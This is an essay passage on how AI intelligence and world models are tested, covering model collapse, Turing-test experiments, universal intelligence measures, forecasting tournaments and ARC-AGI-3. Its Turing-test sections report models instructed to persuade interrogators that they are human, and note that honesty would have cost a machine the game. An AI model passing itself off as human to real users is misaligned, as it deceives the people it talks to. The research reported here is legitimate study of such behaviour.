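Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models had been trained on descriptions of experiments like this one, so they might recognise the game and reproduce the published results. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contaminated training data can spoil some experiments, but answer that it doesn't rule out group effects and that the outcome differed between models. That seems a fair answer about which name wins, since no textbook would specify which letter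 a particular group should settle on. It is less convincing about the tendency to coordinate at all, which the models could easily have picked up from human text.

Jelinek and colleagues worry about machines that settle on meanings without people. The experiment is a small example of this, and a mild one because the names didn't refer to anything. Choosing M over Q couldn't make a group wrong about the world, and a person would only have to learn one letter to join in.

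### Learning from one's own output

A system with no partner or game to correct it can still train on data it has produced itself. As a simple example, suppose the robot's whole model of rolls is a normal distribution of their weights, with a mean of 60 grams and a variance of σ². Each round, the robot draws *n* imaginary rolls from its current distribution, discards that distribution, and fits a new one to them.

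On average, the squared distance of the *n* weights from the old mean is σ². But the robot measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies in the middle of the sample and so is a little closer to the weights. The sample's mean misses the old mean by a squared distance of σ²/*n* on average, and the fitted variance is smaller by exactly that amount:

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ²(1 − 1/*n*)

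After *t* rounds, the expected variance is therefore σ²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ. With *n* = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more variance pull this average up, and a typical run would keep only about 13%.

Meanwhile the mean wanders, because each round starts from the last sample's mean instead of 60 grams. If the standard deviation starts at 10 grams, the mean will typically be about 8 grams off after 100 rounds. So the robot becomes more and more certain about a weight that is probably wrong. Statisticians can correct the formula to keep the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks towards zero, while rare runs with a huge variance keep the average from falling.

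Rare things disappear first. Suppose one roll in a hundred is stale, and the robot learns how common stale rolls are from a sample of 100. The chance that the sample contains no stale rolls is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the robot will give stale rolls a probability of zero and never imagine one again, just as the Bayesian learner could never revive a hypothesis it had ruled out.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that language models also deteriorate when they are trained on text written by earlier models. They called the general effect model collapse. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails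 by the ninth generation. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

Many people took this to mean that AI-written text on the internet would ruin future models. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the experiment discards data as nobody would in practice, because new text on the internet adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained models of stories, molecules and images, and found that performance got worse when each round's data replaced the last, but stayed roughly steady when the data accumulated. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error from one round if it accumulates.

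The bell curve shows why. Suppose the robot keeps its first *n* = 100 real weights, adds 100 imaginary ones each round, and refits the curve to all of them. The expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/(4*n*) in the first round, 1/(9*n*) in the second, 1/(16*n*) in the third, and so on. These losses get smaller so quickly that they total less than 1%, however many rounds there are.

Keeping the old data stops the decay but adds no new information. If the first 100 rolls happened to be unusually heavy, the robot will keep overestimating how much rolls weigh. By 2025, the debate was partly about what "model collapse" means. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict, and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. The danger now looks limited to systems that discard most of their original training data, though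 some theorists still find that even a small share of generated data can cancel the benefit of a larger training set.

A system needs new information to improve, and an outside verifier can provide it. AlphaZero, the clearest case, trained only on its own games and didn't collapse, because the rules gave each game a true result. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model make up programming problems and try to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model became better at programming and mathematics, although it had already learned to read and write from human text. The disk-space reward that Alhajir and colleagues propose would also serve as a verifier. They justify it with the principle that "fitness beats truth", meaning that a system which survives longer is better even if it does worse on human tests. They have not demonstrated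 that such a system avoids collapse.

*Beyond Model Collapse*, which Yunzhen Feng and colleagues presented in 2025, found that imperfect verifiers could still select generated data good enough to prevent collapse in matrix calculations and news summaries. But the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe remained in 2026, because nobody had a comparable way to check whether a new concept is worth having.

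The choice of verifier also determines what the system eventually learns. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Bingji Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied this, again using linear regression. Filtering a model's output through a verifier improved the model at first, but over many rounds it pulled the model towards the verifier's assumptions. If the verifier was biased, the early gains stalled and could reverse. Suppose the person checking the robot's imaginary rolls is convinced that stale rolls spring back. She will catch many of the robot's mistakes, such as a roll that weighs a kilogram, but she will also throw out every stale roll that crumbles. After enough rounds, the robot will predict that all stale rolls spring back.

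## Tests in which people are the judges

A person who screens a robot's imaginary rolls can transfer her own mistakes to it. Human judges matter even more in the best-known test of machine intelligence, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, because their verdict is the whole result. For decades no machine came close to passing. Some now pass, at least in short conversations, so we can ask what passing shows about a machine's picture of the world.

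### The imitation game

Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but put it aside. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", we could get it from a Gallup poll, which he thought was absurd. He proposed asking instead how well a machine could do in a game.

The original game is played by three people, as Proudfoot explains in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman she can't see, and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead her, while the woman tries to help her, probably by telling the truth. Turing then gave the man's part to a computer and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the interrogator questions a person and a machine and says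 which is the person.

The written messages hide things that Turing thought irrelevant, because he didn't want to penalise a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". He meant a pass to be enough to show thinking, but he accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

According to *Who are you?* (2026), Turing predicted that machines of around 2000 would fool 30% of judges for five minutes, but those figures were never part of his criterion. Many people remember them as the test itself.

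### What kind of fact is a pass?

Philosophers disagree about why Turing thought he could swap one question for the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* lists three answers:

- On the behaviourist reading, there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if you think, so a machine that passes is thinking.
- On the inductive reading, which James Moor defended in 1976, a pass is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates what matters in a thinking person's brain.
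- On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as a thinker.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, defends the last of these in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022). She relies on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. Proudfoot compares this to a common view of colour, on which being red is partly a matter of looking red to normal people in normal light. She takes Turing's criterion to be roughly that a computer thinks if an average interrogator finds it intelligent in a game that someone actually plays and that can cover any subject.

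Her best argument is based on the odd design of the game. If Turing had only wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have given it problems to solve, without hiding it, adding a human rival or requiring it to deceive anyone. These features make sense if the test depends on the interrogator's reaction and Turing wanted to keep that reaction fair. For example, an interrogator who sees minds everywhere will see one in both contestants, so this tendency shouldn't favour the machine.

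Other readers of the 1948 report disagree. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against emotional judgements of intelligence, not making them part of the concept. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that a criterion based on subjective reactions would not help engineers build an intelligent machine and would encourage them to build a deceptive one. Proudfoot replies that engineers also need to know when they have succeeded, and that they can use a criterion for this even if it doesn't help them build the machine.

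If Proudfoot is right about Turing, and Turing was right about intelligence, then whether the kitchen robot is intelligent depends partly on how people react to it. Their reactions still don't affect whether its forecasts about rolls are correct, since a stale roll crumbles regardless. Her reading also leaves open whether a robot that has never met anyone is intelligent, because the criterion describes only one way to qualify.

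### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

For decades, more people commented on the test than built serious candidates for it. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the Loebner Prize, an annual competition, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize for a robust pass. Language models then revived interest in the test. In an online game in 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They guessed correctly 73% of the time when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot.

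That game had only two parties, so players had to compare their partner with their own idea of a human. Turing's three-party version is probably harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person. In earlier three-party tests, judges correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the three-party version with newer models. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had up to five minutes to question two witnesses, one human and one AI, on a split screen. She then said which was human, how confident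 she was and why. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The AI witnesses were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was included as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. Some language models received only basic instructions, including that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

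In a later experiment, 205 more people from Prolific played 396 games that lasted a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human:

| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
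| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. All three models with the persona passed. (Turing's own standard was slightly different. He would have compared these figures with how often a man can pass himself off as a woman, which nobody measured here.)

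GPT-4.5's result is strange for a test of indistinguishability. Across both groups, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They could tell the two apart but mislabelled them, so reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly beat another in the same test. They conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit her idea of an AI.

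The persona result matters more for the dispute about AGI. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona, which instructed it to use slang, and 36% without it. The trained network was the same both times, so whatever it had learned about the world hadn't changed. If the score can move that much anyway, the test can hardly be a sensitive measure of a system's world model.

The interrogators' questions support the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61% of games, asked about things such as opinions, feelings and humour in 50%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style of writing. One of the more reliable reasons was the witness's lack of knowledge. One interrogator said the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know".

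This also means we can't conclude from a pass that the machine appeared intelligent, as Proudfoot's criterion requires. In these games an interrogator might pick a witness because it seemed less clever, whereas Turing could assume that an average interrogator who took a machine for a human being also found it intelligent. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Benjamin Bergen seems to agree that the test has changed. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

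### Longer games, Finnish and speech

Bergen also suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how, since researchers had to supply the persona. An experiment in Finland casts some doubt on this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

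They expected the model to fail. There is much less Finnish than English to train on, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But in 36 games of between 30 and 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Segersven and Henttonen scored this as:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

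A score of 1 would mean that every judge was right, and guessing would produce a 0. So the model passed by the standard set in advance.

That standard is easy to pass when there are few judges, because the model fails only if the judges do significantly better than chance. With 36 verdicts, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who were right 68% of the time and never undecided would score 0.36. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that Finns can reliably spot the model, but they may still do better than chance.

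Segersven and Henttonen also analysed the reasons for 178 judgements made during the games. Judges who relied on language, for example by taking slang or a missing comma as a sign that the writer was human, were wrong much more often than right. Those who looked for personal memories and tastes did slightly better than chance, and those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better still, though that difference could be luck.

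Judges do better when they can hear the machine. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged recorded spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and several called most of the dialogues human. Passing a test judged by AI models would therefore mean something different from passing one judged by people.

Jones and Bergen leave games with expert judges to future work. They found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better at spotting them, but a well-informed student isn't a practised specialist. Expert judges would make the game harder, though Proudfoot points out that Turing wanted an interrogator who wasn't an expert on machines. The strictest planned version may be the one in a 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing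 test by 2029. Each of its three judges gets two hours with every contestant.

### A very large table of answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass every version of the test and still not be intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It could converse as well as its programmers, but it only looks up replies, and Block thought all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

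The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Jones and Bergen's short games had about eight messages, so the judge sent about four. If she chose each one from only 1,000 possibilities, far fewer than the real number of sensible messages, the table would need 1,000⁴ entries, or a trillion. In the 15-minute games she sent about 11 messages, so the table would need 1,000¹¹ entries, or 10³³, far more than all the world's computers could store.

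Proudfoot gives this reply on Turing's behalf. Turing knew about such machines and discussed one in a 1952 radio broadcast. On her reading, his criterion covers only machines in the actual world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. In a 2026 discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, he argued that once we admit that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, we have to look at how a system produces it.

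Both seem right about different claims. Block's machine refutes the behaviourist claim that passing the test is the same as thinking, but it does much less to weaken the inductive claim that passing is evidence of thinking. A fossil footprint is good evidence of an animal even though someone could have carved it, as long as such carvings are rare. If every machine that people can build has to do more than look up answers to pass, then a pass is still evidence that the machine does more. Language models do seem to do more, since the Othello network kept making legal moves in games whose openings the researchers had removed from its training.

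But that something more needn't be a good model of the world. Block's programmers could fill the table with their own false beliefs, and a judge who shared those beliefs wouldn't notice.

### Adding hands and eyes

Stevan Harnad, who also posed the symbol grounding problem, thought Turing's test covered too little of what people can do. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) and related papers, he proposed the Total Turing Test. The candidate must be a robot that can do everything we can do with objects and people, and people must be unable to tell its behaviour from ours. It has to recognise a bread roll, pick it up and put it away, as well as talk about it.

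Harnad didn't think even this would prove the robot had a mind, but he argued that we have no better evidence that other people have minds. He also suspected that a machine couldn't pass the written test indefinitely without such abilities, because a pen pal can always ask about the world.

The evidence is mixed. In a test with rock climbers that Segersven and Henttonen describe, a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But in Jones and Bergen's games, asking about the weather or human experiences was one of the interrogators' least effective strategies. A model can draw on the great deal people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, but they may have written less about fear on a particular kind of rock.

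Turing might have answered that clumsy hands are as irrelevant to thinking as an inability to win beauty contests. That is a reasonable answer if the question is about intelligence in general. But Harnad's addition is valuable for testing whether a system's picture of the world is any good, because part of the score now depends on what physically happens, such as whether the robot drops a roll, and not only on the judge's opinion.

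The rest of the standard still comes from people. A kitchen robot that handled every roll perfectly would fail the Total Turing Test if it put the rolls away with the sponges, because people don't do that.

### Seagulls

Robert French developed that worry in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there devise a test for flight, which something passes if nobody watching it on radar can tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and beetles all fail because they don't fly like seagulls.

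French thought Turing's test has the same flaw, and that judges could exploit it with questions about associations we pick up without noticing. For example, people recognise the word "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". They also tend to agree about invented words, so most would think "Flugly" a better name for a teddy bear than for a glamorous film star. A judge could ask a sample of people such questions beforehand, then check whether a contestant's answers match theirs. French argued that only something that had lived in the world as we have would give the right answers.

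The judge might ask the kitchen robot which is the odd one out of a roll, a sponge and a pat of butter. Most people would say the sponge. The robot would say the butter, because it doesn't spring back. That answer isn't a mistake, but it would immediately show the judge that she is talking to a robot. If the robot said that a stale roll would spring back, it would be wrong, but a judge with no roll in front of her might not notice. If she believed the same thing, the mistake would make the robot seem more human.

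A capable system with its own worldview can fail a Turing test because it differs from people, even if it isn't wrong about anything. It may also fail because it knows more than a person would and doesn't hide it. Honesty would be a handicap too. In 19% of games in Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators asked witnesses directly whether they were human, and a truthful machine would have lost all of those games.

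This happens to people as well. Segersven and Henttonen mention earlier research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. They had lived different lives there from the majority, and their difficulty is no reason to conclude that they were less intelligent or understood Finland less well.

French was probably wrong that a machine would need to have lived a human life to give human answers. In 2001, Peter Turney replied with a simple program that answered some of French's questions appropriately. It used a search engine to count how often words occurred together on about 350 million web pages. Language models are trained on far more text and have learned many of our associations from it. However, the interrogators in the recent experiments didn't survey people first and compare their answers with the machine's,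 so French's strictest version of the test hasn't yet been tried on current models.

Turney's reply makes the test even less informative about worldviews. If a machine can learn from text what people would say, the kitchen robot could too. It could keep its springy group for its own use and still answer "the sponge" when asked for the odd one out, much as an anthropologist can explain which foods a community considers unclean without avoiding them herself. A pass would then show that the robot knows our categories, but not that it thinks in them. Anyone who holds that an AGI must keep agreeing with people has to decide whether it must think in our categories or only know them, which would be enough to put the food away correctly.

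### Counting opinions

If a conversation with a judge doesn't settle whether a machine can think, we might ask many people directly. Researchers have held several such polls, though Turing thought a poll was an absurd way to answer the question.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. It asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Among 327 active researchers, 51% said yes, and 67% said yes if the model could also learn from other data, such as images. Only 36% thought text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands. The survey closed months before ChatGPT appeared, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

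Philosophers divide over the underlying questions too. David Bourget and David Chalmers had 1,785 responses to the 2020 PhilPapers survey, whose main results include these:

| Question | Most popular view | Main alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is truth? | Correspondence with facts: 51% | Deflationism, on which there is little more to "it's true that it's raining" than "it's raining": 25% |
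| What fixes the content of thoughts? | Partly things outside the thinker: 58% | Only what is inside the thinker: 26% |
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes: 80% | It depends on minds: 7% |

Peirce's definition of truth as the end of inquiry belongs with the epistemic theories, favored by about 10% of philosophers. The result on content fits Putnam's argument about elms and beeches, but it doesn't mean that 58% of philosophers think meaning requires a community, because the things outside the thinker that content depends on could be the trees, the experts or both.

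More recently, researchers have surveyed people about AI systems directly. In a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, by Mathur, Liang and colleagues (April 2026), reports a survey of 200 adults in the United States on whether current AI agents have social intelligence. Participants readily said that they do have it, and judged mainly by how the agents behave, not by whether they thought the agents had intentions of their own. They were much keener for such agents to be available to other people than to use one themselves. The researchers had given them definitions and pictures beforehand, so their answers partly reflect those definitions.

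### A claim that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests) and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. They start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They say we infer other people's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that today's models qualify by the same standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* gives extracts from the comment.

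They also answer the objection that language models lack world models. In their view, a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Ali Hasan, a philosopher in the discussion, complained that this conflicts with John Searle's argument that a program could answer every question correctly and understand nothing. But the definition is close to what engineers mean by the term, and it isn't easy to satisfy. The taxi network trained on shortest routes didn't, because it couldn't cope with detours.

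Maudlin's objection is more troubling for them. He compares inferring thought from behaviour to judging fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been working hard on convincing fakes. Engineers trained language models to produce what people produce, so output like a thinking person's is weaker evidence of thinking in a model than in a person or even an alien, and it isn't biased to treat it that way.

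That seems correct about conversation, but it is less persuasive about abilities that an imitation would need to have in order to work. A wax pear can look right without being edible, but a fake umbrella that keeps the rain off is an umbrella. If a language model correctly predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has done yet, its training on human text is no reason to discount the prediction.

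Daniel Story, another philosopher, pointed out a tension in the comment's use of "anthropocentric bias". Chen and colleagues apply that label to the demand that an intelligent system have a body, but they define general intelligence as a list of what humans can do, and humans can do a lot with their bodies. The definition also has French's problem, because it would exclude a system that was superb at tasks no human can attempt but poor at many of ours.

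Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. To that extent, the relevant researchers could end the disagreement by voting on a definition of AGI, as astronomers did for "planet" in the dispute over Pluto. But they couldn't decide by vote whether a particular system meets that definition.

On questions of that second kind, a poll can still be evidence. Suppose 100 experts answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each "yes" vote then multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" vote divides them by 1.5. A 51–49 split for "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.5², or 2.25, while a 67–33 split multiplies them by 1.5³⁴, or nearly a million.

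Two-thirds of a field agreeing about language models doesn't justify that much confidence. The calculation goes wrong because the experts aren't independent. They studied with the same people and read the same papers, so they may all have made the same mistake. It also assumes that each expert is right more often than not, which a poll can't establish. If each had only a 40% chance of being right, the same 67–33 split would be equally strong evidence for "no". To find out how often they're right, someone would have to ask them questions whose answers later become known, and count their correct answers.

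## Tests in which outcomes decide the score

An outcome-scored test of an expert counts how many of their answers turn out to be correct, so nobody has to judge how intelligent the answers sound. A chess game is also scored by its outcome. But someone still has to choose the questions or the game, and a system may do well only because the choice happened to suit it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this problem by combining every possible test into one score.

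### Every test at once

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the definition that Weinbaum and Veitas later criticised, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, into a formula. The agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in *E*

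- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and that never pays more than 1 in total reward.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ in some fixed programming language. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine.
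- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent reasoning prefers simple explanations. If you see 2, 4, 6, 8, you expect 10 next. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58.

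Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button pays on every turn, and the shortest program for this is 3 bits long. In the second, the paying button alternates, starting with the left, and the program is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Robot A always presses left, so it gets all the reward in the first environment and half in the second. Robot B alternates, so it gets half in the first and all in the second:

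Υ(A) = 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.141

Υ(B) = 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.094

Robot A wins because it does better in the simpler environment. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to score very low. It excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that just records which actions have led to reward would score higher.

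AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights them by simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. The measure can't be calculated exactly for the same reason, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

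### A change of language

The measure involves no human judge, but someone has to choose the programming language. In another language, alternating might be the default, and keeping the same button rewarded might take extra instructions. If the program lengths swapped, the robots' scores would swap too, and Robot B would count as more intelligent. Miller's invented weather words caused the same problem for attempts to measure closeness to the truth.

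Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way but expected the effect to be small for capable agents and simple languages. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be almost as large as the scale allows.

Suppose AIXI, using its original language, would start by pressing left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which an agent that presses left first never gets any reward, while any other first move brings full reward forever. They then choose a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With another choice of language, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

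Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than any other if we drop the weights and require the better agent to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action forever and never rewards the second's, and another does the reverse.

Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are contrived, but ruling them out on that ground would take a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. Requiring a short translation into some standard language doesn't help, because someone then has to choose the standard.

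The same paper has a result about agents that matters at least as much to the dispute over AGI. Suppose the kitchen robot believes there is a 10/11 chance that touching the bottle will end all its rewards for good. On the scale from 0 to 1, it expects more than 0.1 from squeezing rolls and at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from touching the bottle, so it keeps squeezing rolls. Doing so never produces evidence against its belief about the bottle, so the belief never weakens.

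The robot's forecasts about rolls could become arbitrarily accurate while it remained completely wrong about the bottle. This is a serious problem for the view that a system can be judged by its own improvement. A learner that only forecasts is safer, because it receives observations whatever it believes. For such a learner, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Engineers could make the robot explore more, but it would then have to try things it thinks are probably disastrous.

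### Disagreeing with the crowd

Forecasting tournaments use a much smaller set of tests, and people can actually run them. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score or something similar. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an AI system disagrees with the average human forecast on four questions:

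| Question | Crowd | System | Happened? | Crowd's penalty | System's penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the port strike last until Friday? | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Will the housing bill pass? | 60% | 85% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Will the minister resign? | 20% | 50% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Will the bridge close? | 10% | 30% | No | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.33 | 0.13 |

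The system won easily, although it did worse on the bridge. In a Turing-style test, a judge who shared the crowd's opinions might have marked it down for all four answers.

Four questions are too few to prove much, though. Even if the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, the system would have had about a 30% chance of beating the crowd by luck.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If you believe that an event has probability *p* but announce *q*, your expected penalty is:

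*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

You can't do anything about the first part on the right. The second is zero only if you announce what you believe.

AI forecasters have improved quickly by this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks models and people about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In October 2025 it reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, did better, scoring 0.081. The institute projected that if the trend continued, models would match them around the end of 2026.

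The forecasting site Metaculus also runs seasonal tournaments that people and AI systems can enter. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 tournament, and an AI system had reportedly won one by September 2026. A single tournament has too few questions to show that the winner is the best forecaster, but an AI system that keeps finishing near the top probably isn't there by luck.

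These results favour calibration against the world, since a system gains nothing by agreeing with people who are wrong. But people write the questions and the rules for settling them. A tournament in early 2006 might have asked how many planets the International Astronomical Union would recognise at the end of the year. The system sealed off with its telescope would have said nine, and it would have been marked wrong because the union reclassified Pluto that August. Even the answer to a question about inflation depends on which goods statisticians count.

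The kitchen robot couldn't enter a tournament without learning our words. Its forecast that a rubber glove will spring back may be excellent, but tournaments don't include questions about gloves. They also favour questions that people find interesting and can settle within months, so they can't measure the value of a new concept that takes decades to prove useful.

### Games without instructions

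ARC-AGI-3 also removes the words. It is a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how efficiently a system learns something new (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning.

The designers rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can block one another. They ban letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go", so a robot that had learned to flash red for fresh rolls would be at no disadvantage.

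The score for each level depends on how many actions the system uses compared with people who tried the same level:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If people typically need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. It can get slightly more than 100%, up to a limit, by using fewer actions than people. Later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the third, and fails the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25%.

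So the game's rules determine whether the system has won, but people decide how much a win is worth and which games are in the test. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games.

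This way of choosing games also leaves out anything that people can't do, so ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't measure a system's skill at games that none of the ten testers could beat. French used his seagull example to make a similar complaint about Turing's test. In ARC-AGI-3, though, a system can play in a completely unfamiliar way without losing points, as long as it wins in few actions.

The score counts actions and ignores cost. If it had counted dollars, people would have comfortably beaten GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The model's best result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

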